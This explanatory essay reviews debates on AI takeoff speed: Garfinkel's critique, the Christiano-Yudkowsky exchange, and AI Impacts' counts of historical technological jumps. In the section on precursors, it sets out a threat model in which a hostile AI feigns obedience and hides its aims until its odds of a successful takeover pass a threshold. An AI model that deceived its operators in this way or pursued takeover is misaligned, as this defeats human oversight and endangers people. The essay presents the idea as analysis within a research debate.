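Bostrom argued that nearly all goals favour gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Garfinkel also didn't think this could be used to predict how an AI that people actually build will behave. He replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, because only one combination has them all shut, yet nobody expects to fly in one with a window open. Engineers don't pick designs at random, so the prediction depends on whether the process that produces an AI tends to select harmless goals, which can't be determined by counting the possible goals.

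The most serious challenge to this part of Garfinkel's case was a newer idea called mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues an aim of its own. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people now use contraception. Training could likewise reward one thing and produce an AI that pursues another, and the difference might not show until circumstances change. A participant in the discussion called this the best current case for AI risk, but admitted that nobody had yet stated it crisply. Garfinkel agreed that such arguments had become more influential among safety researchers than the ones in Bostrom's book, and he wanted someone to work out how strong they were. If they are sound, the cleaning robot's good behaviour in training is much less reassuring, because it would no longer show that the designers had got the aim right.

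### How much the critique was meant to prove

Garfinkel argued that the detailed arguments for AI risk had gaps, and that the ones avoiding those gaps were barely worked out. He did not claim to have shown that AI was safe or that an intelligence explosion was impossible. In 2019 he said that many of the newer arguments came down to "a couple of blog posts written in the past year". Donors were already giving millions of dollars to the field and large numbers of people were already changing careers for it, and he would not have felt comfortable advocating either if the whole case for treating AI as an existential risk had depended on those posts.

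Even so, Garfinkel supported expanding the field. He saw no sure way to improve the distant future, and he thought AI safety was a neglected area with at least plausible ways to help. When asked in 2020 how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe in the next century, he said 0.1% to 1%. He thought this was low for someone in his field but more than high enough to justify a lot of work. A commenter suggested, as a rule of thumb, that people who accept the classic arguments should put the risk at around 10%, and people who reject them but expect powerful AI should put it at around 1%. Garfinkel found those numbers reasonable, but added that someone who really accepted the classic arguments might be justified in a figure well above 10%.

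For Garfinkel, the gaps in the argument made a difference of roughly a factor of ten. They had less effect on what he thought people should do. One commenter in the same discussion, who was considering writing a defence of sudden emergence, guessed that even tripling everyone's belief in it should change what people did by no more than about 10%, since so much useful work would be worth doing either way. Garfinkel encouraged the commenter to write the defence. He thought sudden emergence was one of the main issues that determined how pessimistic people were about AI, and that it should affect both how much attention AI got compared with other causes and which disasters safety researchers prepared for.

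One of Garfinkel's slides suggested that if people had missed important problems with the classic arguments until recently, they should also worry about their ability to judge new ones. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, objected that he and others there had seen many of those problems years earlier. He was pessimistic about AI anyway, for reasons he thought the classic arguments mostly failed to capture. Garfinkel replied that he hadn't meant that nobody had noticed, and mentioned Hanson and Grace as earlier critics. He thought one change was that people were stating the objections better, and he singled out a 2018 post by Paul Christiano against fast takeoff as especially influential.

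## Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds" and Yudkowsky's reply

The post Garfinkel singled out, *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), dates from February 2018. In it, Christiano argued that AI was more likely to transform the world through accelerating progress spread across many groups than through a breakthrough inside a small one. He also explained why each of the arguments he knew for a fast takeoff failed to convince him. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky worked through the essay in a chat channel, quoting passages and objecting to them, and Christiano joined him later that evening. MIRI published the transcript on 22 November (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

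### A slow takeoff that ends in an explosion

Bostrom had sorted takeoffs by how long they last, but AI Impacts points out that people rarely specified what must happen for a takeoff to count as having occurred. Christiano used world output as his measure. He defined takeoff as slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Output currently takes about 25 years to double, and doubling it in four years would require average growth of about 19% a year.

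"Slow" is a misleading name for this. Christiano expected hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as output rises. The simplest equation with this property is

dY/dt = aY²

where *Y* is output and *a* is a constant. The growth rate is *aY*, so doubling output also doubles the rate at which it grows. This is Bostrom's path with falling recalcitrance, applied to the whole economy instead of one machine, and each doubling again takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes eight years, the path looks like this:

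| Year | Output | Length of the latest doubling | Annual growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 6% |
| 8 | 2 | 8 years | 12.5% |
| 12 | 4 | 4 years | 25% |
| 14 | 8 | 2 years | 50% |
| 15 | 16 | 1 year | 100% |

This counts as a slow takeoff because the four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins. Yet the formula reaches infinity in year 16, only four years after the four-year doubling ends. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about a later model of takeoff, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which slopes continuously but is too steep to ski down safely.

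Christiano therefore argued that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI has large effects sooner, before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from 2021. Christiano was holding the arrival date of superintelligence fixed, while Yudkowsky was measuring from the present. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, AI causes upheaval during the 2030s in a slow takeoff but not in a fast one. But someone who believes in a fast takeoff might expect superintelligence in 2030, and in that case the world would stay normal for longer under a slow takeoff.

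Yudkowsky also rejected Christiano's description of the fast-takeoff view, in which economic growth leaps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He didn't expect the statistics to show such a leap, and mainly forecast that growth would stay at about 5% a year until everybody "falls over dead in 3 seconds". If an AI's conversion of the solar system counts as the first one-year doubling of output, he was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before it.

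The definition separates the two views, but a bet on it could only be settled in Yudkowsky's favor after everyone was dead. Christiano suggested an earlier sign, 10% growth in world output in a single year, which he thought very likely before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but agreed that such growth, if it clearly came from AI, would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own. No four-year doubling of world output has happened yet, as both men would have expected.

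### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one, and that this AI would already transform the world, bringing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would.

He supported the second step with an economic argument. If a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier, train an AI that merely transformed the world, and make enormous profits for six months. The same argument applies to military power, since a rival could have spent less, earlier, and used the resulting advantage to seize whatever the leader was building.

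Yudkowsky accepted that one can nearly always find a precursor by looking hard enough, but his reply to most of the essay was that the precursor need not have nearly the same effects. He argued that technology produces cognitive ability, which in turn affects the world, and that either step can be abrupt even when the technology improves smoothly. A system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, he noted, but not ones that flew 80% slower. He also asked for an earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, or a cryptocurrency that preceded Bitcoin by a year and carried a tenth of its transactions.

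His most important example was concealment. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators expects them to catch it, so it does nothing suspicious. An AI that can hide everything attacks. To put numbers on this, suppose a hostile AI values a successful takeover at 1 and getting caught at −9. If *p* is its chance of success, it gains from acting only when

*p* − 9(1 − *p*) > 0

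which means that *p* must be above 0.9. As its chance of success climbs from 50% to 89%, the operators see no change in its behaviour. Between 89% and 91% it goes from apparent obedience to an attempted takeover.

This refutes the claim that a smooth rise in ability must have smooth effects. Yudkowsky meant his examples only as counterexamples to a bad inference, and complained that people tended to treat them as the foundation of his whole view. But Christiano's claim was about what usually happens, which counterexamples do less to undermine. The argument about money also still holds wherever investors can see the precursor's value and are free to sell what it makes, so its strength depends on the later disputes about hidden insights and regulation.

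### Humans and chimpanzees

The hardest example for Christiano was human evolution. Yudkowsky wrote that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase produced a species that took over the planet.

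Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for technology, science or passing on culture. A trait under selection changes gradually, but other traits can change very fast. A small change to a chimpanzee might therefore make it much better at technology, because nothing had favoured that change before. AI developers, by contrast, will aim for usefulness from the start, so they will pick up such improvements as they go. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years but forgets to have a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from almost zero to millions overnight, but only because management had ignored something obvious.

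*Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits this answer into two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that humans would have advanced far more gradually if evolution had been selecting for culture from the start. The second is that people, unlike evolution, will continually optimise for whatever makes AI more capable. The second claim requires engineers to aim for usefulness and recognise it, but not to be cleverer than evolution. An ability that none of their tests measures could still build up unnoticed.

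Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are useless for building nuclear plants because their intelligence isn't general. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people produced brains that could later handle physics, chemistry and metallurgy, without a separate adaptation for each. And natural selection works by adding genes, "and not too many of them". If so few genes made so many fields accessible at once, then some small change in design can produce a very broad gain, whatever AI developers are aiming at. He granted that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming at generality. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 already had a shallow kind of generality with no close parallel in animals. But he saw no reason to conclude from this that AI would have a large economic effect years before it reached the deeper kind of generality.

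Christiano had argued in Bayesian terms that the prior probability of his explanation limits how much anyone can learn about intelligence from the chimpanzee case. Suppose a person starts out 20% confident that intelligence by its nature arrives in a jump. If it doesn't, there is still some chance that evolution would produce one because it was selecting for something else. If she puts that chance at 50%, learning about humans and chimpanzees raises her confidence from 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. If she puts it at 5%, the same evidence raises her confidence to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%.

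Most of the dispute is about that calculation. Christiano thought his explanation was plausible even before looking at the evidence, and much simpler than supposing that intelligence is unlike all other technologies. Yudkowsky thought that theories that explain away the few contradictory cases usually deserve low priors. Neither gave a way to determine the number. Alexander ended up agreeing with Christiano that the example should carry little weight, and noted that Yudkowsky kept returning to this analogy despite saying he distrusts analogies.

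### Missing insights and the universality threshold

A jump could also come from a single missing idea, which Christiano called the "secret sauce". He thought this pattern was uncommon in the history of technology, and that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked believers in fast takeoff for their best examples. Yudkowsky's list included fission weapons, the Wright brothers' wind tunnel, the transformer (the neural network design used in GPT-3) and, again, humans and chimpanzees. He also named two systems from the AI company DeepMind, AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 had shocked specialists even though its predecessor had already surprised them.

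Christiano replied that such jumps happen where few people have invested much. A large laboratory can get far ahead when it enters a field previously led by individual programmers. He expected AI to attract heavy investment by the time it mattered. He guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research in 2021, and expected this to reach trillions as people saw what was coming. With so much money in the field, competitors would already have found the easy improvements. He accepted that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year.

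The next day, Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's forecast requires AI to have no "secrets" left, using the investor Peter Thiel's term for things that people could know but few yet believe. Everyone must know which path leads to advanced AI and invest in it as soon as it pays. Otherwise, someone could spend $1 billion on the crucial path before anyone else has spent $100 million on it, even if trillions go to other kinds of AI. Similarly, the Wright brothers spent far less than the world spent on transport, and the first atomic pile cost far less than the world spent on weapons. Yudkowsky conceded that AI might turn out like chipmaking, with many firms making small improvements in a known direction, but he refused to treat that as the normal case.

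This disagreement was about whether money goes where the breakthroughs are, which can be observed. So far it mostly has. The most capable systems since 2021 have been large language models, and companies were already investing heavily in them. But heavy investment did not produce the many near-equal competitors that Christiano's argument suggests. *Lossy self-improvement*, a more recent essay against fast takeoff, describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Christiano also predicted in 2021 that competition would reduce the large markup on Nvidia's AI chips and that the company would fall behind other firms exposed to AI, but Nvidia instead became the most valuable company in the world.

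The universality threshold is a variant of the missing insight. A universal system could learn to do anything, given enough time, while a system below the threshold eventually gets stuck. Christiano argued that if universality is so useful, developers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it early, so the first universal AIs will be weak. He thought people instead pictured a weak AI as a handicapped human who suddenly crosses the threshold when the handicap disappears. He suspected that people could already have built a universal AI in 2018, and hadn't bothered because it would have been extremely slow.

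Yudkowsky agreed it was "very plausibly true" that the first general systems would be weaker than humans, and he expected general AI long before anyone tried to build something as complicated as a chimpanzee. He objected that Christiano's argument required a system that could double the world economy in four years without leading to anything more dangerous in the meantime. A weak first system does not guarantee those four years, because its owners might give it 100 times as much computing power as soon as it showed promise. It might also start with advantages that early humans lacked, such as fluent programming, exact arithmetic and access to its own code.

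Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed about how general AI might begin, but not about how long the next stage would last. Language models have since spent several years in the middle ground that Yudkowsky found hard to imagine, where they are useful across much of the economy but still unable to escape their makers' control. He had not ruled this out. When Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if AI were a big deal in ten years with "no crazy AGI", he said he would be mildly surprised, but not too much.

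### Deployment lag

Even a brilliant invention takes time to spread, and a long enough delay could hide AI's progress until the last moment. Christiano thought the delay would shrink gradually between current AI, which is slow to deploy, and very powerful AI, which he expected to be fast.

Yudkowsky thought that much of the delay came from regulation and bureaucracy, which a somewhat better AI would not remove. His main example was Covid vaccines. If designing a vaccine takes a day and testing, approval and production take another 300, an AI that designs it instantly cuts the total from 301 days to 300. An AI able to get around the regulators could cut nearly all of that time, but by then it could also do much worse things. He made the same point about translation software, which cannot open borders, and about construction, where the law forbids much worthwhile building. This was one of his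 reasons for expecting world output to stay on trend until the end.

Christiano answered by listing things AI could help people make more cheaply, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might block all of them, but he thought it unlikely that every government would.

In one of the few exchanges that visibly changed someone's understanding, Christiano said his main update was that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a hugely profitable AI, even if they could do so with one that ended the world. Regulation alone could therefore make output statistics jump, even if AI's abilities improved smoothly. This makes world output a weaker test of whether AI progress is continuous. Years of ordinary growth would also be no evidence for Yudkowsky's deeper claim about sudden gains in intelligence, since regulation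 would explain that growth just as well.

### Mediocre self-improvement and the reactor

Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement as to everything else, although it was supposed to be the part of AI with no precedent. He expected AI that speeds up AI research slightly to come first, then AI that speeds it up significantly, and then AI that speeds it up radically.

Yudkowsky wrote "Oh, come on" and returned to his example of a nuclear reactor with multiplication factor *k*. After *n* generations, the number of neutrons is *k*ⁿ times the starting number. The table gives this multiple for two values of *k*, one just below 1 and one just above.

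| | *k* = 0.999 | *k* = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 generations | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| After 10,000 generations | 0.00005 | 22,000 |

The two piles are almost identical, but after 10,000 generations one contains nearly 500 million times as many neutrons as the other. An engineer could raise *k* through this range as smoothly as she liked. The mathematical point is correct, and it shows that gradual improvement in a feedback loop need not produce gradual results.

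Alexander found the metaphor hard to apply. AI research has no obvious equivalent of losing neutrons, so any AI that can steadily improve itself is already "critical" in some sense. The important question, in his view, is whether each discovery makes the AI smarter quickly enough to make up for the easy discoveries running out.

The piles in the table also have no external source of neutrons, while AI research has human researchers to keep it going. A closer analogy is a reactor with a steady external source. Below the threshold, its neutron count settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times what the source adds in each generation, which is 10 times at *k* = 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. The same formula applies to partly automated research in the discussion of Garfinkel's argument, and the neutron count gives the same kind of warning because it climbs steeply well before *k* reaches 1.

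People would get that warning only if *k* rose slowly enough, because the count takes longer to settle as *k* approaches 1. Yudkowsky's other argument was about this timing. He wrote that people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI in the last 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms. An AI that was mediocre at improving itself might therefore come only a month, or an hour, before one that was great at it. He complained that Christiano had assumed "before" meant five years instead of five days.

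The comparison with evolution shows that the stage was short by evolution's standards, but not how long it would last in AI research. Alexander thought Christiano had the better argument here. He pointed out that in some laboratories interns do much of the work while a brilliant professor solves the problems they can't, so partial research ability clearly exists and is useful. He also thought that Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, had probably already made AI research a little easier, even though superintelligence wasn't days away. *Lossy self-improvement*, written when AI tools were abruptly changing engineering and research jobs, argues that self-improvement has become real without leading to a fast takeoff. If this kind of help counts as mediocre self-improvement, the stage has lasted for years. Yudkowsky might say that it doesn't count, since in the chat he mocked the idea that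 using AI to lay out a computer chip could be the precursor Christiano had in mind.

### When does AI overtake human researchers?

Christiano's best answer to the hour-long explosion came in the live conversation. He said that at some point AI will double the research output of the whole AI field, people and AI together, with every practical delay included. It might then take another six months for AI to double the pace again, then three months, and so on. He asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its own ability in ten seconds, rather than as soon as it was about as fast as they were.

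Suppose human researchers produce one unit of progress a year, and AI's contribution starts at an eighth of a unit and doubles every year. Total progress is then 1.125 units in the first year, followed by 1.25, 1.5 and 2, and in the fourth year AI contributes as much as humans do. The next two totals are 3 and 5. Progress accelerates quite sharply around the crossover, as Christiano said it would, but AI is still improving at about the same pace as before. Its improvement becomes very fast only later, as its own work feeds back into the rate. If the doubling time keeps halving, from 12 months to 6 to 3 and so on, all the doublings together take 24 months. This picture therefore also ends in an explosion, about two years after the 12-month doubling begins.

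Christiano applied the same reasoning to the sudden prototype that Yudkowsky feared. He argued that if some machine could foom in a day, then a machine built years earlier could have done it in a month, and that earlier machine "would have been the one to foom".

Yudkowsky did not accept Christiano's terms. He wasn't sure he could put "roughly as fast as the humans" into a short sentence that fit his own way of thinking, and he asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution. He also doubted that anyone could measure real AI progress, since he didn't know what would go on the vertical axis of a graph. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task falls, or how quickly results improve when spending stays constant. Yudkowsky said the first would be cool to measure, but not obviously relevant to anything important.

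He did find a weakness in the argument. If journal editors or other human gatekeepers set the pace, the field might never move twice as fast, however good AI became. Christiano accepted that his forecast would then be wrong. He added that a hard takeoff was very likely if people would not or could not use AI for AI research and then one day became willing. Unused ability could build up in the meantime, much as it had in his account of the chimpanzees.

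The essay's treatment of full automation has a related problem. Christiano wrote that by the time humans leave a process, they will be improving its output only modestly, so their departure will not suddenly remove a bottleneck. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly described how horses left transport or how people stopped mattering in Go. Christiano's argument also depends on how AI and human work combine. He is right if AI can do whatever people still do, only somewhat less well. But if the last 1% of the work needs a human and nothing can proceed without it, that work limits the speedup to a hundredfold, and removing the human removes the limit.

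The crossover argument is still stronger than the general appeal to smoothness. It relies on a rate that people can at least try to measure, rather than a feeling about how technology behaves. Anyone who believes in an overnight explosion also has to explain how AI's contribution to research passes the human level without spending time near it. Yudkowsky's explanation was that a general ability would appear suddenly in a strange prototype, which returned the debate to chimpanzees and missing insights.

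### The burden of proof

Yudkowsky's broadest complaint was that Christiano never argued for slow takeoff as the default and only wrote as though readers already accepted it. Christiano had concluded that each argument for fast takeoff was "perfectly consistent with" continuous, accelerating growth, so none of them undermined it. Yudkowsky asked what people would think of an essay from a mirror universe that treated fast takeoff as the default and showed that each argument for slow takeoff might fail. He admitted that his reply was not calm, and said that he was tired and had lost a lot of hope.

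Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming that events such as AlphaGo had proved him right without saying beforehand what he expected. When pressed, Yudkowsky said his confident views were about what happens after AI has left the human range. He called the period before that turbulent, and very little in it would have surprised him. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful in one industry after another, which gave him far more opportunities to be wrong. They looked for something to bet on that night but didn't find anything.

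Alexander compared the dispute to a long walk across a gently sloping plateau. After a thousand miles, he wrote, anyone who says there is a huge cliff just out of sight needs more evidence than someone who expects the slope to continue. Three smaller cliffs along the way would make little difference. Yudkowsky thought the walk had been full of cliffs, and that people kept calling it smooth because they could always find some measure that had changed smoothly.

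Christiano was much less certain of a slow takeoff than his essay's reputation suggests. He told Alexander that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. After the debate, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus lowered the chance of a four-year doubling coming first by about 4%, to 69%, which is close to Christiano's own figure. In a small survey by a reader, Rafael Harth, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). So the exchange seems to have moved some of its audience towards Yudkowsky, even though the older story had been losing support among researchers for years.

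Christiano and Yudkowsky both argued from examples they had chosen themselves. Yudkowsky cited reactors, aeroplanes and Bitcoin, and Christiano cited the long record of economic growth and of technologies that improved a little each year. These examples cannot establish which pattern is normal. That would require counting how often technologies improved abruptly in a set of cases chosen without regard to the answer, and neither man had such a count.

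## AI Impacts on how often technology jumps

Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, had been working since 2015 on a count of how often technology jumps, to find out whether AI was likely to jump on its way to human level. It published its reasoning so far in February 2018, the same month as Christiano's essay. It measured each jump, or discontinuity, by how many years the old trend would have taken to make the same progress.

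AI Impacts had by then verified about five jumps of more than ten years of progress and knew of several other likely ones. It concluded that large jumps were very rare, at least on measures that people naturally use and want to improve. It excluded cases where something appears for the first time. For example, the number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one in a day, which is infinitely many years of progress on that measure but is not interesting.

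### Is AI an exception?

AI could still be unusual, so AI Impacts examined eleven arguments that it is. It gave essentially Christiano's answer to the argument about humans and chimpanzees, that evolution was not selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at. It added that humans might owe their success more to language and shared learning than to cleverer individuals. According to a related argument, more hardware should produce disproportionately better AI, because somewhat bigger brains seem to have made such a difference for humans. AI Impacts replied that if hardware helped that much, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it long before they reached human level.

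AI Impacts accepted that an intelligence explosion, though not strictly a discontinuity, might feel like one to people living through it. But it objected that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough, or for long enough, to dominate the world. This is one of its weaker replies, because there is no need to reason from feedback loops in general if the strength of this one can be estimated. AI Impacts said that quantitative models showing very fast growth could change its view.

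AI Impacts answered the argument that a single missing idea could unlock intelligence by saying that people have invented many simple things and jumps are rare anyway. It was more dismissive of the argument that copying could turn the first human-level AI into millions of AIs almost overnight. Any software can spread like that, but a new audio player changes little because it replaces a slightly worse one that is already on every machine. AI Impacts thought copying could make an existing jump bigger but could not see how it would cause one.

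The argument that thresholds cause jumps is harder to dismiss. A boat that improves a little every year may one day be able to reach the next island. AI Impacts gave an economic answer, using the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres per second. If current guns reach 100 metres per second, manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. The buyer then gets a far better gun at a far higher price, so bullet speed jumps but value for money hardly does. AI Impacts did not know how well this theory fits the facts. The theory also requires manufacturers to know where the threshold is and roughly how to reach it, and Yudkowsky doubted that this holds for AI.

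Uneven skills could also cause a jump. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough for the road, it may be much better than people at noticing cyclists, so cyclists' safety could jump when the cars arrive. AI Impacts replied that new technology usually assists people before it replaces them, and drivers already use computers to navigate. It conceded that this isn't true of every skill, since a computer can't make a human driver as fast as it is.

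Several of these replies, including those on the single algorithm and on uneven skills, rely on jumps being rare, when they would be common if the argument were right. These replies are therefore weaker if the estimated base rate of jumps is too low.

### Counting the jumps

AI Impacts published its finished count in April 2020, in an updated version of its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group had collected about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs that showed abrupt changes. It then investigated the cases that looked likely to contain a jump and had usable data. It chose cases this way because it wanted to know how easy large jumps are to find and when they happen, so its frequencies are at best a loose upper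 bound for technology in general.

For a trend that rises by a steady amount each year, the calculation is

jump in years = (new value − old value) / (past progress per year) − years elapsed

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, are a good example. The record temperature for superconduction had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year and stood at around 30 kelvin in 1986. In 1987 a new ceramic raised it to just over 90 kelvin. At the old rate, a rise of 60 kelvin would have taken about 146 years, so it came about 145 years early. AI Impacts put the figure at 140 years.

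The result depends heavily on the curve fitted to past data. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which put it around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of Royal Navy ships had been growing roughly hyperbolically, on a curve that would reach infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

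AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred. Because some of the data were sparse or noisy, a researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear break from the earlier trend, and AI Impacts called the clear ones "robust". Twelve trends, or 32%, had a robust jump of more than a century. Ten events accounted for all of these:

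| Event | Measure | Years of progress gained at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of any man-made object | 227 |
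| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

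Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had inferred that few existed because good examples were hard to find, but her team kept finding jumps where it wasn't looking for them. A month later, AI Impacts updated the 2018 analysis, which still called the base rate "extremely low".

### What the jumps had in common

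Most jumps occurred in features of a product, such as its size, rather than in how well it did its job. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but its payload was small and it was only accurate enough to hit a city. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. Even nuclear weapons, by far the most important case, were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

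Some famous inventions hardly show up in the trend data. AI Impacts found no jump in progress at reducing American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived. The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, also had no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

Transatlantic flight is the case that best supports Yudkowsky's view. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the record-holding ocean liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But the crossing required a range of some 1,600 miles, and the first aeroplane to manage it, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Years of gradual improvement in speed had no effect on transatlantic travel until aeroplanes could fly far enough. Missiles crossed a similar threshold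 in 1957. So smooth progress in a technology can produce an abrupt effect, as Yudkowsky said. But Grace pointed out that anyone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump in missiles.

Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Growth rates changed sharply in fifteen of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Grace described this as a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, people who have just seen a jump should expect faster progress and shouldn't count on a pause to adapt.

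### What should AI be compared with?

In December 2021, MIRI published a follow-up conversation to the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, also from that autumn, in which the participants argued about whether this kind of history was relevant to AI at all. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked them to imagine an alien telling people in 1800 that new physics will let them build bombs powerful enough to level a city, and to consider how likely those people should think it that such a bomb would also destroy the Earth.

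Rohin Shah suggested a probability of about 5%, supposing for the sake of argument that one technology in twenty had made a comparable leap. Bensinger replied that the bomb's power depends on physics, and that the sizes of past boats and buildings are almost no help in estimating it. He thought the same about AI. In his view, general intelligence has already taken over the world once, so anyone who knows they are building something like a human mind should stop consulting averages for technology as a whole. He compared relying on those averages to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it might not have your book because most shops don't sell books.

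Shah replied with the example of a stranger called Alice. If all you know is that she has a home in the United States, you should think there is less than a 10% chance that she has a fake skeleton hidden in it. If you then learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween, you should raise that estimate a lot. Shah was willing to do the same with AI, but he had seen no detail comparable to new physics, and he didn't think the human brain was a different kind of thing from existing neural networks. He and Bensinger agreed that specific knowledge can override a base rate, but disagreed about whether anyone had such knowledge about AI.

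Yudkowsky thought natural selection, humans and human-level AI formed an obvious group, though he admitted that it was too small and too varied for a proper statistical argument. Christiano asked why *Homo erectus* and modern AI didn't belong in it. He instead drew comparisons with past AI and with technologies such as batteries, solar panels and microscopes, which have one boring year after another. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, didn't see how he could give this sort of jump more than a 5% chance without also believing countless start-ups that promise to revolutionise their industries. As far as he knew, none of Peter Thiel's many investments in ambitious physical technology had come close to its original vision.

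Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, gave what seems the best reason for using the historical record. Even if ships and bridges have nothing to do with intelligence, their history is evidence about how often inventors make great leaps of insight. If such leaps are rare, AI is more likely to arrive by a route that doesn't need one. Bensinger replied, correctly, that this wouldn't show how powerful the resulting AI would be, but it is evidence about whether a weaker version is likely to come first.

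### A less selective sample

The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who had also independently checked some of AI Impacts' cases, objected that the 5% was too low. He had taken 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, and judged each one mostly by reading its article. He thought 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which gives a rate of 24%.

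That figure is closer to 5% than it looks. Sempere guessed that only a third of the big jumps would meet AI Impacts' standard for large, robust jumps, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%. A researcher from AI Impacts noticed that the group had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies. Sempere had listed seven of them as big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of those seven. If the same proportion held for all 12, about five would meet the standard, or 10%. Seven cases is a very small sample, and Sempere warned that his own interest in jumps might have led him to see too many.

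Shah accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a big jump somewhere in a field's history. He gave a much lower chance for AI because the question was about a jump at one particular point, around human level, in a field where many people had worked for 60 years. He also knew of nothing that seemed likely to cause one, and the jump in question was far bigger than most of Sempere's. He disputed some of the examples, such as the sharp rise in petroleum use after 1850, because use shoots up whenever a better product replaces a worse one. He would have wanted to see a jump in people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances.

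### Does the measure miss what matters?

One critic of Sempere's sample thought the distinction was nearly useless, because anyone who searches enough archives can find a measure that rose smoothly, and coronavirus cases also follow a smooth curve. The critic suggested asking instead whether a change came too fast for the people affected to respond, and wondered whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he hadn't smoothed over abrupt changes. He had counted radar as a jump even though it improved through several versions during the Second World War, partly because German submarines became much less effective once it was in use.

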